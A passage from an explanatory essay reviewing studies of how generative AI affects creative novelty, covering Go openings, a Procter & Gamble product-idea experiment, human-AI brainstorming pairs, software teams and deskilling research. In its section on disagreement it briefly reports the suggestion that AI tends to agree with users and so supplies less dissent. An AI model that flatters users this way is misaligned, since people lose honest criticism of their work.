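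So the openings became both newer and less varied, just as the writer in the example of the bottle stories moved away from past fiction and towards her neighbours. A whole game can still be new when its corners are standard, because the players can arrange familiar corners in unfamiliar ways. Choi and colleagues also found that players spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, which they can't prepare with a program.

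The strongest players converged the most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because programs recommend moves without explaining them, and only a very good player can work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. If so, AI made specialised skill more valuable, but greater skill didn't keep players from becoming more alike.

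AI's effect on go openings looks less important over a longer history. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers the first two moves of 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. It measures variety as an effective number of openings, much like the measure of chart music. Variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately afterwards. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. Players had experimented far more in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals tried radically new openings.

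These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first two moves are a much coarser measure than eight moves in a corner. Beheim also found that the number of ways players continued one common opening grew in the internet years, then fell after AI arrived. My best reading of the two studies is that AI narrowed how players carry out an opening, while their choice of opening had already narrowed for other reasons.

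Some of the evidence people cite to show that Go players imitate AI is weak. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, makes the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. But in a study by Shin and colleagues, whose data mostly predate AlphaGo, about 40% of professional moves matched the choice of the AI program KataGo. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, but 37% is not clear evidence of copying.

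Lee Sedol says he learned Go as an art, and that it stops being one if players copy moves "from an answer key". The remark comes from an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in a forum thread, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (towforce, 2026). Like Chiang's view of art, his complaint doesn't depend on any measure of novelty.

### How far the comparison with generative AI goes

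Kinect gives archaeologists a skill they lack, much as an image generator does for a writer who can't draw. But Kinect only measures whatever the archaeologist points it at, while an image generator determines what the dragon looks like. Drum machines are similar to Kinect in this respect, since apart from some preset rhythms they play what the musician programs. Kinect and drum machines are therefore evidence about tools that take over part of the execution and leave people to supply the ideas. If most ideas form during execution, as Chiang argues, one might expect Kinect to have made research less original, and there is little sign of that. However, its users still did the rest of their research themselves, whereas someone can ask a language model for the topic, the plot and every sentence.

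Go programs are closer to generative AI because they propose finished moves. But they play a single game, which has a winner. Some of the convergence in Go is towards better play, and Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns gave the two sides more equal chances, which is the purpose of a standard pattern. No opening sentence is best for all novels, so novelists would gain less by converging. The latest Go programs also learned by playing against themselves instead of from human games, so they could find good moves that no human had considered. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, and a story has no final score to show that an odd choice worked. Go may therefore overstate how much novelty AI can bring.

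Many people now share a few generative models, just as people shared earlier tools. Thousands of researchers used the same camera, but it probably did little to make their conclusions alike, because they pointed it at different things. Go players asked a few strong programs for the best move and got similar answers. Sharing a tool seems to matter more when the tool makes more of the decisions, and generative AI can make nearly all of them.

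Generative AI works in every field at once, while a Go program or a drum machine affected only one. Chart music became varied again when a style that had developed elsewhere arrived. Beheim found that Go openings since the Second World War were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and less varied when those communities merged into a few large ones. The merging began before AI, with international tournaments and the internet, and comparing a few historical periods can't prove that it caused the decline. But if new styles develop in separate communities, a model that advises all of them could reduce variety more than those earlier tools did.

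## Can one person with AI do the creative work of a team?

A camera or a Go program takes over one part of a job, but a language model can also do some of what a colleague does, such as suggesting ideas, filling gaps in someone's knowledge and commenting on a draft. Researchers can so compare it directly with a human partner.

Two experiments published in 2026 compared pairs of people with individuals using AI, and their results seem to conflict. In one, employees of a large company who worked alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. In the other, pairs of people came up with more varied ideas than people who worked with a chatbot.

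### A day of product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees from research and development (R&D) and commercial jobs spent a day on a real problem facing their own part of the business.

The researchers assigned participants at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from R&D and one from the commercial side, who mostly didn't know each other and worked on a video call. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, and everyone who had it got an hour's training. Each person or pair listed five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10. Four of the researchers work for Procter & Gamble, but the experts did not know who had written a proposal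 or whether AI had been used.

| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical proposal by one person with AI scored higher than about 64% of the proposals by people working alone without AI.

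One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. A partner raised scores by 0.24 and AI raised them by 0.37, but both together raised them by 0.39, well short of the combined 0.61. Pairs with AI scored only 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. We would expect this if AI and a colleague provide much of the same help. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the gain for people working alone came from AI standing in for a colleague. They call the estimate indicative, and it could be too high, because there may also be a limit to how much any kind of help can improve a one-day proposal.

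The results for less experienced staff suggest that a colleague helped mainly by bringing experience with new products. Without AI, pairs in which neither person regularly worked on new products did hardly better than an inexperienced person alone (0.02). When at least one of them did, the gain from having a partner was 0.31. Inexperienced people who worked alone with AI gained 0.32. The estimates for inexperienced pairs are imprecise, but the pattern fits Jones's theory that people need partners mainly for their knowledge.

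When one person worked with AI, the AI often wrote most of the proposal. In many of the AI-assisted proposals, more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the chat tool. These proposals averaged nearly 900 words, compared with about 380 for people working alone without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues checked whether the experts preferred long proposals, and found no link between length and quality among those written without AI. But few of those were likely to be close to 900 words, so this check can't show how the experts reacted to the longer ones. The five short ideas that people listed at the start are better evidence, and these were already better on average when people had AI.

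Companies often care more about producing a few outstanding ideas than about the average. Pairs with AI were the only group significantly more likely than people alone without AI to write a proposal in the top tenth. This is limited evidence for teamwork, because it rests on about 19 proposals from pairs with AI and about 9 from people alone without it. Pairs with AI did not differ significantly from people alone with AI or from pairs without it.

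A pair also takes two people's time. If two employees with AI work separately, and each has a 7.7% chance of writing a proposal in the top tenth, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, the same as for a pair with AI. This is similar to the results of the brainstorming experiments, though the company would still have to recognise which proposal was better.

### Better proposals that were more alike

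The experts also scored each proposal for novelty. Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't report these scores separately, but they say in a note that the scores closely followed those for quality. By this measure, replacing a colleague with AI did not make a proposal less novel. Experts who score several qualities at once may let their overall impression influence each score, but feasibility scores hardly differed between the groups, so the experts weren't just giving the better proposals higher marks for everything.

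These scores measure the novelty of single proposals, not how much the proposals differ from one another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in a note that the AI-assisted proposals were closer to one another in meaning. They respond to the worry about homogenisation by saying that AI didn't narrow the range of quality, since the gap between the best and worst of the five initial ideas was about the same in every group. But similar ideas can still vary in quality, just as thirty pupils' essays about the same dog can range from terrible to excellent. So AI seems to have made individual proposals more novel while making the group of proposals more alike, as it did with openings in Go.

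The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues see this as a gain, because AI helped people think beyond their own profession. They also found no sign that the proposals got worse.

AI could also leave a company with fewer kinds of idea to choose from. If a chemist and a marketer each tried to improve a toothpaste without AI, the chemist might propose a compound that repairs enamel, and the marketer might propose selling refills by subscription. With AI, both might propose a whitening toothpaste with a sensible marketing plan. Each proposal would be more balanced than before, but the two would be more alike.

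We can't tell from the ratings how often this happened, because two equally technical proposals can be completely different. AI-assisted proposals were closer in meaning, which makes a loss more likely, but that finding covers AI-assisted proposals in general and doesn't compare chemists' proposals with marketers'.

Putting two professions on the same call didn't reliably blend their views. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that the more influential partner usually got their way. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly over about the same range, so AI seems to have balanced the pairs' proposals more than it reduced their variety.

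### Disagreement and judgement

The brainstorming experiments banned criticism, so they couldn't show whether disagreement between colleagues is useful. The Procter & Gamble experiment provides some indirect evidence, because people had to choose one of their five ideas to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. A random choice would have picked the best idea 20% of the time. AI users still ended up with better ideas on average, because all five of theirs tended to be better. They also seem to have judged their finished work less accurately, since they were less likely than individuals without AI to expect a place in the top tenth, although their proposals were better.

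Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that human teammates bring friction and dissent, while AI tends to agree with the user, and that people may understand an idea less well when AI helped produce it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The paper doesn't report how often partners disagreed, and people with AI may not have used it to choose.

Choosing the best idea may also have been harder with AI. The best idea is much easier to spot among scores of 8, 5, 5, 4 and 3 than among scores of 8, 7.9, 7.8, 7 and 3, even though both sets have the same range. If AI produced several good ideas of similar quality, its users would choose the best one less often even if their judgement was just as sound, but their mistakes would also matter less.

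Disagreement might also help people come up with ideas. Andrew Hargadon and Beth Bechky argued in a 2006 field study that creative solutions often come from brief moments when colleagues' conversation brings up connections that none of them would have made alone. At Procter & Gamble, however, pairs without AI did not list better ideas than people working alone with it, which suggests that such moments were not common there. In that workshop, people without AI had an advantage in choosing ideas, not in coming up with them. But the partners were strangers who had only one day together, and people may need to know each other well before they can disagree productively.

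Working with AI was also more pleasant. Over the day, enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more among people alone with AI than among people alone without it, by 0.46 standard deviations. Pairs without AI exceeded the same baseline by 0.27. People with AI also reported less anxiety, frustration and distress. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that some tension may help people explore ideas more deeply, so a smoother experience could do harm in the long run. Zohar and colleagues make a similar argument about friction, but a one-day experiment can't show whether it's true.

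A writer who wants disagreement can ask a chatbot to criticise her draft. The experiment found that people who used AI as they liked for a day were worse at picking their best idea. It didn't compare a model told to criticise with one that wasn't, so AI might still be able to provide useful disagreement.

### A person and a chatbot against two people

In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the experiment that favoured human partners, Lai, Luchini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to work with another person or with GPT-4o, forming 68 human pairs and 72 human-AI pairs. One task was to think of original uses for an everyday object, such as a brick or a fork, in a few minutes. The other was to write a short story. Partners took turns, so each contributed about equally.

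Two of the researchers, Roger Beaty and Clin Lai, described the results in an interview with Penn State's news service, *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026). Human pairs thought of about 10 uses for each object, and human-AI pairs about 12. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, compared with 3 for the humans' ideas. The ideas of human-AI pairs seemed more original at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length.

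To see why length matters, take two uses for a brick:

- Make red paint.
- Grind it to powder and mix it with oil to make red paint.

These are basically the same idea, but the longer version sounds more inventive. If an originality score rewards the extra words, a wordy partner will look more creative than it is. But extra words can also be part of the idea. Explaining how to turn a brick into paint solves a problem that just saying "paint" does not. Controlling for length could therefore remove credit for some real creativity as well as for padding. The control makes more sense for short suggestions than for product proposals.

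The clearest difference was that the pooled ideas from human-AI pairs were much more alike than those from human pairs. People's own ideas, with their partners' contributions left out, were also more alike when they worked with AI. So the AI seems to have changed what people came up with, as well as adding its own predictable ideas.

Lai suggested that people may have put in less effort when their partner was an AI, but stressed that this was speculation. People may also have stayed close to the ideas the AI had just given them, which psychologists call anchoring. Another explanation, from Beaty, is that people draw on their own unusual experiences, while a language model's training makes it predictable. That would explain why the AI's ideas were alike, but not why people's ideas became more alike when they worked with it.

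The human pairs' advantage also grew during the task. The semantic distance between ideas rose in both groups, but it rose more, and more steadily, when two people worked together. This may be because people build on each other's ideas and so move further from the obvious uses, or because people got bored with the chatbot.

An earlier experiment found something similar, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. Researchers in Germany had 202 university students work with another person, ChatGPT or Google on tasks such as finding unusual uses for a pair of trousers and imagining a world without food. The human pairs came up with more original ideas than the students who used ChatGPT or Google.

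Both experiments used pairs, which lose little from taking turns to talk. A group of six might have done worse against one person with a chatbot.

### Why the results differ

Both main experiments found that ideas were more alike when people worked with AI, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. They differ mostly on whether AI was as good as a human partner, for several likely reasons.

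The tasks differ in how much knowledge they need. A good proposal for a new razor depends on facts about materials, factories and customers, and a model that has learned from a huge amount of text can supply many of them. If a partner is valuable mainly for their knowledge, AI can replace much of that value at Procter & Gamble. Thinking of odd uses for a brick takes little specialised knowledge, but a partner can add different memories and associations. A model is a poor substitute for these because it gives similar answers to everyone.

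Dell'Acqua and colleagues scored the quality of individual finished proposals, while Lai and colleagues measured how much a set of short ideas varied. So a company might prefer one person with AI when it needs one good proposal, but two people when it wants a wide range of ideas.

Procter & Gamble's employees had also been at the company for more than ten years on average. That experience may have made them better at rejecting the AI's bad suggestions and giving it useful context. But expertise can't be the whole explanation, since AI also helped the employees who rarely worked on new products.

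The way people used the AI may matter too. At Procter & Gamble, participants could question the tool, ignore it or have it write nearly everything. In the brick task, they had to take turns with it, which makes for a fair comparison with a human partner but isn't how people normally use a chatbot. Turn-taking also guaranteed that about half the contributions came from the AI, regardless of quality.

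The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day and the brick task took minutes, but more time alone doesn't seem to help. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports research in which people and AI did not become more creative together over repeated rounds unless the researchers told them to develop ideas jointly. So human pairs may improve steadily partly because of something people do without instructions, such as building on what their partner has just said.

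Both experiments used versions of GPT-4, so the choice of model explains little of the difference. OpenAI released those versions in 2023 and 2024, and today's models are much more capable, which limits how far the results apply to AI now. Today's models would probably write better product proposals, but it is less clear that they would give more varied suggestions, since a model can become more accurate without becoming less predictable.

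Both experiments also compare a human partner with an AI one, although a team could have both. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) studied groups trying to guess a word, with a clear measure of how well they were doing. Groups that mixed people and AI did best, and their guesses remained highly varied. This is some evidence that people and AI complement each other, but the task has a right answer, so it is more like Go than like writing a children's book.

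### Do software developers still ask their colleagues?

Even if an experiment shows that AI can replace a colleague, people may not use it that way at work. Software developers are a good group to study because they adopted AI early and constantly ask one another for help.

Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 people from four companies in February 2026 for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity and Collaboration of Software Teams*. Many said they now ask AI things they would once have asked a colleague. One intern said, "Instead of asking my colleagues for advice, I end up asking the AI." A test team leader with 14 years' experience said that developers shared less of what they had learned with each other, and that people learn much more from such exchanges.

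Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Marie Salomon and colleagues, which found that developers increasingly consult AI first but still go to colleagues about complex decisions and questions that depend on a project's context. They interrupt one another less, but they also have fewer of the conversations that pass on unwritten knowledge.

This is fairly direct evidence of substitution, but it comes from people's own accounts of their work. Ribeiro and colleagues did not count conversations before and after AI arrived. They also recruited only people who already used AI, at first through their own professional contacts, so the 13 participants may not be typical.

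Replacing these conversations isn't always a loss. Another intern thought that asking AI about basic things freed up more experienced colleagues' time. Some of the lost conversations, such as those about what an error message means, probably had nothing to do with new ideas. But a junior developer who asks a colleague about an error message may also learn why the team built the program as it did, and see a better way to build it. If Hargadon and Bechky are right about where creative solutions come from, it is hard to know in advance which conversations a team can do without.

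The developers also disagreed about how AI affected their creativity. One technical lead said that it listed options his team had not considered, but that ideas no longer flowed as they had before. The developers mostly used AI to find and build solutions, and rarely to work out what users needed. So people still seem to choose the problems, though the researchers may have found this because they interviewed technical staff and not the product managers who usually make that decision.

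Other teams bring AI into the conversation. One engineer said that during discussions among his colleagues, someone will often open a chat to see what the AI suggests. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of software developers in small Italian firms, some participants thought AI harmed team dynamics, while others thought it could improve discussions. One said that discussions with colleagues were more effective when he could explore an unfamiliar topic with AI beforehand. In that case AI makes colleagues more useful to each other, because they don't have to spend the meeting explaining the basics.

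AI can also let more people take part. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who built software by describing what they wanted to an AI. A designer who can't program can now make a working prototype to show an engineer. But the interviewees also described new problems of trust and responsibility within teams, and worried about relying on AI too much. A designer who can make her own prototype could also decide that she doesn't need an engineer.

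Collaboration may also move to a later stage of the work. Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, followed 21 people in three projects at a large consulting firm for about 13 months, before and after they got AI tools. Afterwards, participants said they spent less time writing code together and more time reviewing it and fitting the pieces together. Tomaz and colleagues conclude that AI changed collaboration without reducing it.

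The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The study measured how much work the teams finished and how much code they wrote, but relied on comments and observation for collaboration. The teams were also given training and a shared channel for swapping tips about AI, which produced some of the new discussions. One developer said he hardly needed to look things up in online forums any more. Forums are a kind of collaboration between strangers, but a study of teams would not count a decline in their use as a loss of collaboration.

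People now collaborate on reviewing, and whether that matters depends on when new ideas form. If ideas mostly form before the work starts, colleagues who review a finished draft can still judge them, and the Procter & Gamble results suggest that people without AI are relatively good at judging. The brainstorming research even suggests that people should think of ideas separately and meet later. But if Chiang is right that much of an idea forms while people carry it out, reviewers see the work after most of the choices have been made. They can point out a bug or reject the whole design, but they are less likely to suggest, halfway through, that the team should build something else.

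## Does relying on AI weaken the skill that new work needs?

The writer who generates the pictures for her children's book works without an illustrator and never learns to draw. If people get new ideas partly from practising a craft, as Chiang and Lebakeng believe, people who skip the practice may have fewer of them. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) suggest that people who rely on AI may get worse at having ideas at all. They outline ways to test this, but their paper is theoretical.

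The worry joins three separate claims:

- AI lets people without training make work that looks skilled.
- People who use AI learn less, or lose skill they already had.
- People with less skill make less novel work.

The first two claims are probably true of calculators, but the third probably isn't. People who are bad at arithmetic can get the right answers, and many adults have forgotten how to do long division, but it is hard to think of any new mathematics that went undiscovered as a result.

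### Can AI stand in for training?

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, reports two experiments on graphic design that separate having an idea from carrying it out. The first involved 192 students at a university known for its design courses, of whom 84 were studying design and the rest were studying subjects such as marketing. Each student designed a poster to promote a rural county in south-east China, spending about 10 minutes on ideas and sketches and about 27 minutes turning them into a finished poster. The researchers randomly gave students an image generator for the ideas, the finishing, both or neither. Three professional designers scored the sketches and the posters from 1 to 7 for novelty, among other things.

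The second experiment repeated this with 120 working designers and a newer image generator, Midjourney V6.1. The designers entered a real competition to advertise farm produce from a low-income area.

The table shows how AI changed the results, in points on the 7-point scale, compared with similar people who had no AI. The sketch figures come from people who had AI only for ideas, and the finishing figures from people who had it only for finishing.

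| Who | Novelty of the sketches | Novelty added while finishing | Extra time spent finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students not studying design | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1 minute (could be chance) |
| Design students | +1.3 | +0.2 (could be chance) | +13 minutes |
| Working designers | +2.7 | +0.6 (could be chance) | +15 minutes |

Students without design training gained from AI at both stages, which fits other evidence. Hou and colleagues cite studies of programmers, advertising writers and customer-support staff in which less experienced people gained the most. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped inexperienced staff about as much as an experienced colleague did.

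The researchers compared the untrained students' posters with posters by other untrained students, so these gains don't show that the posters looked skilled. The average finished poster scored only about 2.5 out of 7 for novelty. The estimates are also rough. Students who had AI for ideas only and students who had it throughout did the same thing at the ideas stage, yet AI raised novelty by 1.3 points in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The difference may be chance, or students who expected more help later may have made less use of the help they had.

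Hou and colleagues conclude that AI helps novices carry out their ideas but doesn't help experts. Their evidence for this is weak on novelty. The gain in novelty from using AI was statistically significant among untrained students and not among design students, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. Working designers also gained about as much as the untrained students. The evidence is clearer that AI added more complexity to untrained students' posters than to design students', and that it slowed trained people down. Design students who used it to finish their posters took 57% longer than those who didn't.

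Most of the novelty AI added came at the ideas stage. If we add up the two stages of the second experiment, working designers who had AI throughout ended about 1.6 points above those without it, and so did those who had it only for ideas.

### What happens when people lose access to AI?

To find out whether people lose ability, researchers have to take the AI away. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, did this with 61 university students. On the first day, all of them worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT while the other 30 carried on without it. On the seventh day, and again about a month later, everyone worked without AI.

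Each day the students had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a pen. They then had as long as they liked to solve a practical problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. The session a month later included only the listing task, and the table gives the results for that task.

| Day | Did the ChatGPT group have ChatGPT? | Novelty: worked alone | Novelty: ChatGPT group | Similarity: worked alone | Similarity: ChatGPT group |
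|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Yes | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | No | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The novelty figure is the sum of raters' scores for all of a student's ideas, so it depends on the object and on how many ideas the student had. The two groups' figures can only be meaningfully compared on the same day. Similarity is the opposite of semantic distance, so a higher number means students' answers were closer in meaning.

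The ChatGPT group was far ahead on novelty while it had ChatGPT, but lost most of its lead on the day it had to work without it. The remaining lead could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues report two conflicting sets of results for day 30, neither of which puts the former ChatGPT users behind. One shows the groups nearly level, as in the table, and the other shows the former ChatGPT users significantly ahead.

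Five days of using ChatGPT did not make the students less creative on this test, and probably didn't make them more creative either. The students who worked alone on those days did no better on it, so there is no sign that they gained anything from the practice that the ChatGPT users missed.

The similarity results are more worrying. A month after the experiment, the former ChatGPT users' answers were still more alike than the other group's. They may have remembered the kinds of answer that ChatGPT gives and reused them. But the gap fell from 0.15 on day 6 to 0.03 on day 7, then rose to 0.06 on day 30, which is an odd pattern for an effect of ChatGPT. The day-30 result also comes from one task, listing uses for a sponge, with about 30 people in each group. The same four researchers published a journal article called *Creative Scar without Generative AI* in 2026, but "scar" is a strong word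 for what the 2024 paper found.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues ran bigger but much shorter experiments. In the first, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects, with two minutes for each. Some saw seven ideas for each object from the language model GPT-4o. Others saw seven strategies for finding ideas, such as combining the object with something else, from a standard checklist. The rest had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

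In this final round, people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had help.

In the second experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles. For example, the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" is "book". Some people got the answers from the model, and others got hints, which were words related to each clue. When they later worked alone, the people who had received hints solved about 11 percentage points fewer puzzles than people who had never had help. Once again, those who had received the answers did not differ significantly from people without help.

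Most critics of AI would expect the reverse of these results, in which people who were given answers did about as well as those who worked for them, and people who were coached did worse. The coaching may have tired people by giving them more to read and think about. They may also have kept trying to use the strategies after the help stopped. Neither would mean that they had lost any ability. Each experiment took about ten minutes, which is unlikely to be long enough for people to lose a skill they have used for decades.

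### Do people learn less with AI?

Most adults can think of odd uses for a shoe without training, but the argument about AI concerns skills that take years to learn, such as drawing or programming. For those skills, the more likely harm is that beginners never learn them.

In the largest study here, researchers in Sweden and Hong Kong compared Chinese pupils who used AI for homework with pupils who didn't, in a sample of about 26,000. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the users scored 20% lower in exams. *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (Rijo, 2026), which seems to cover the same study, adds that homework scores rose by 18%, while the time pupils spent on homework fell from 64 to 45 minutes. The researchers suggest that AI makes tasks feel effortless, so pupils may believe they have learned something when they haven't.

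Pupils who are already struggling may be more likely to use AI, so comparing users with non-users may exaggerate the harm. The pattern is still plausible, because pupils who let AI do their homework get less practice. However, exams mostly reward pupils for learning what everyone else has learned, so lower scores are weak evidence of how novel their work will be. Lower scores would matter most in fields where people must master a lot of existing knowledge before they can add to it, as in Jones's theory.

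Adults who choose to learn with AI have mixed experiences. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), most of the developers surveyed, including many of the experienced ones, said they used AI to learn new technologies. But many said the learning curve was steeper when they used AI to understand something new, and one said he would not use it as a primary source. These are opinions about the tools of 2024, and today's models explain things much better.

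Changing the tools may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking leads them to hand less of it over to AI assistants. Handing over less doesn't guarantee that people learn more, but it is probably necessary for it.

### Do people still want to practise?

People could also learn less because AI makes them care less about the work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in the US and the UK to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. All of them used AI at least twice a week.

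In the first two of the three studies, participants rated how much they had made each work for its own sake, for reasons such as "to grow and learn new things". The average ratings were 4.9 and 4.8 out of 7 for works made alone, and 4.1 and 4.2 for works made with AI. Participants also rated their AI-assisted works as less creative, at about 4.5 compared with 5.4. In all three studies, they felt less like themselves when they worked with AI.

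When Carson and colleagues accounted for how much effort people had put into each work, the gap in motivation disappeared. They conclude that motivation depends on effort, not on AI itself. This is still a concern for practice, because practice is mostly effort. If AI lowers effort, and lower effort goes with less interest in learning, then using AI would still go with less interest in learning.

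A more serious problem is that people chose which works to make with AI. A man might knit a blanket for his granddaughter by hand and use AI to make a flyer for a garage sale, because he never cared much about the flyer. In the second study, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or DIY project as the work they had made alone, but only 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work. Low motivation may therefore be a reason people use AI rather than a result of using it. Carson and colleagues doubted that a laboratory task would produce strong enough feelings, so they did not assign people to use AI. They also didn't ask whether anyone practised less afterwards.

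### Does less skill mean less novelty?

People usually link skill to novelty by arguing that training gives people something of their own to say. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) points out that people spend years developing their own viewpoints and styles, and warns that creative fields will have fewer of these to draw on if AI makes everyone's work more alike. The mathematicians who made the best use of the Soviet results are an example of deep knowledge leading to new work.

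But training can also make people less inventive, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Hou and colleagues describe research in which expert chess players looked at positions that could be won with either a famous five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Most of the experts played the famous sequence and missed the shorter one, although they believed they were looking for the best solution.

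Hou and colleagues think the same effect explains why AI slowed the trained designers down. The image generator didn't fit the designers' established way of finishing a poster. As evidence, they counted changes in screen recordings. Working designers who used AI only for finishing made about 16 changes on average, compared with 13 for those without AI. They were also more likely to say the job differed from their usual routine.

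The recordings fit another explanation equally well. A trained designer may notice and fix flaws in the generated design that a beginner would miss, such as slightly crooked lettering or clashing colours. The extra time would then reflect higher standards rather than rigidity. But the extra work did not clearly increase novelty, so those standards may be mostly about quality.

Skill probably affects novelty differently in different fields. An untrained person can hardly tell whether an idea in mathematics is new, but may have a fresh idea for a poster that a professional designer would have rejected out of habit. The effect of AI on novelty would then depend on which skills people stop learning.

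### Choosing, directing and editing

Defenders of AI reply that people who work with it still need skills, but different ones. *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands* argues that AI takes over routine tasks and frees practitioners for more imaginative and rewarding ones. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) reports the view that writing prompts, experimenting repeatedly and selecting from the results is substantial creative work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes Erickson's research on firms that use AI, which found a "redefinition of roles and skills" instead of replacement, although the human contribution to the finished product became harder to see.

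Selection matters more when ideas are easier to produce. In both of Hou and colleagues' experiments, people with AI tried more ideas than people without it. The working designers tried an average of 3.7 ideas with AI and 1.9 without it. But nearly everyone still took only one idea forward, so the designers with AI had more to reject.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that using AI makes people better at choosing ideas. Liu and colleagues asked students to pick the most creative idea from their own lists, and concluded that the ChatGPT users were no better at it than the students working alone. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI chose their best idea less often than pairs without it. Participants in both experiments had little time to practise, though, and learning to direct an AI well may take years, as learning to draw well does.

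The essay *Dream machine* (2026) argues that the rewards of AI go to people who already know what good output looks like. If that's right, it matters a great deal how people learn to recognise it. People can direct skills they don't have, as conductors do with most of the instruments in an orchestra. But nearly all conductors spent years learning at least one instrument, and most book editors have read thousands of books. If people can learn to judge pictures by looking at many of them, a writer can become a good director of an image generator without ever drawing. If they have to make pictures to learn this, AI will work well for the current generation of trained artists and badly for the next.

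The reply is much stronger for people who would never have trained, because they lose no practice by using AI. Suppose a hundred people generate comics with AI this year, and only five of them would otherwise have learned to draw. Only those five lose the chance to build the skill. The harm could still be serious, because they might have gone on to invent a new style. To estimate it, we would need to know how many people stopped learning, not just how many use AI.

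### Which links have researchers tested?

Randomised experiments support the claim that AI helps untrained people make work that expert raters consider more novel. Experiments have mostly found that using AI for a few minutes or a few days doesn't make people less creative afterwards. The evidence that people learn less with AI comes from comparisons of school pupils, and the evidence about motivation comes from people's memories of works they chose to make with AI.

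The argument that AI reduces novelty by weakening skill depends on two claims that none of these studies tested. The first is that people who use AI for years become worse at a craft such as drawing, or never become good at it. The second is that people who lack such a skill because of AI make less novel work.

Existing methods could test both whether relying on AI weakens skill and whether new work needs that skill, though the study would take time. An art school could randomly assign half of its first-year illustrators to do their coursework by hand and the other half to use image generators. At the end of the course, all the students would illustrate the same story twice, once by hand and once with AI. Judges who didn't know which group a student belonged to would score how much the pictures differed from existing illustrations and from one another. If the students who had trained by hand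 made more novel pictures even when everyone used AI, then practice would contribute something to novelty that AI doesn't replace. If they did so only when everyone drew by hand, the skill would matter for novelty only when people worked without AI.

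## Does help from AI make different people's work more alike?

When people had AI, their proposals at Procter & Gamble were more alike, and so were the uses they suggested for a brick. The best-known experiment on this pattern used very short stories.

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the UK without regard to how well they wrote. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned them to write without AI, with the option of getting one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of getting up to five. Writers got an idea by pressing a button that sent GPT-4 a request for a summary of a story about their topic. They couldn't change this request or copy and paste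 the result.

Of the 100 people offered one idea from the AI, 82 took it, and 93 of the 98 people offered five took at least one.

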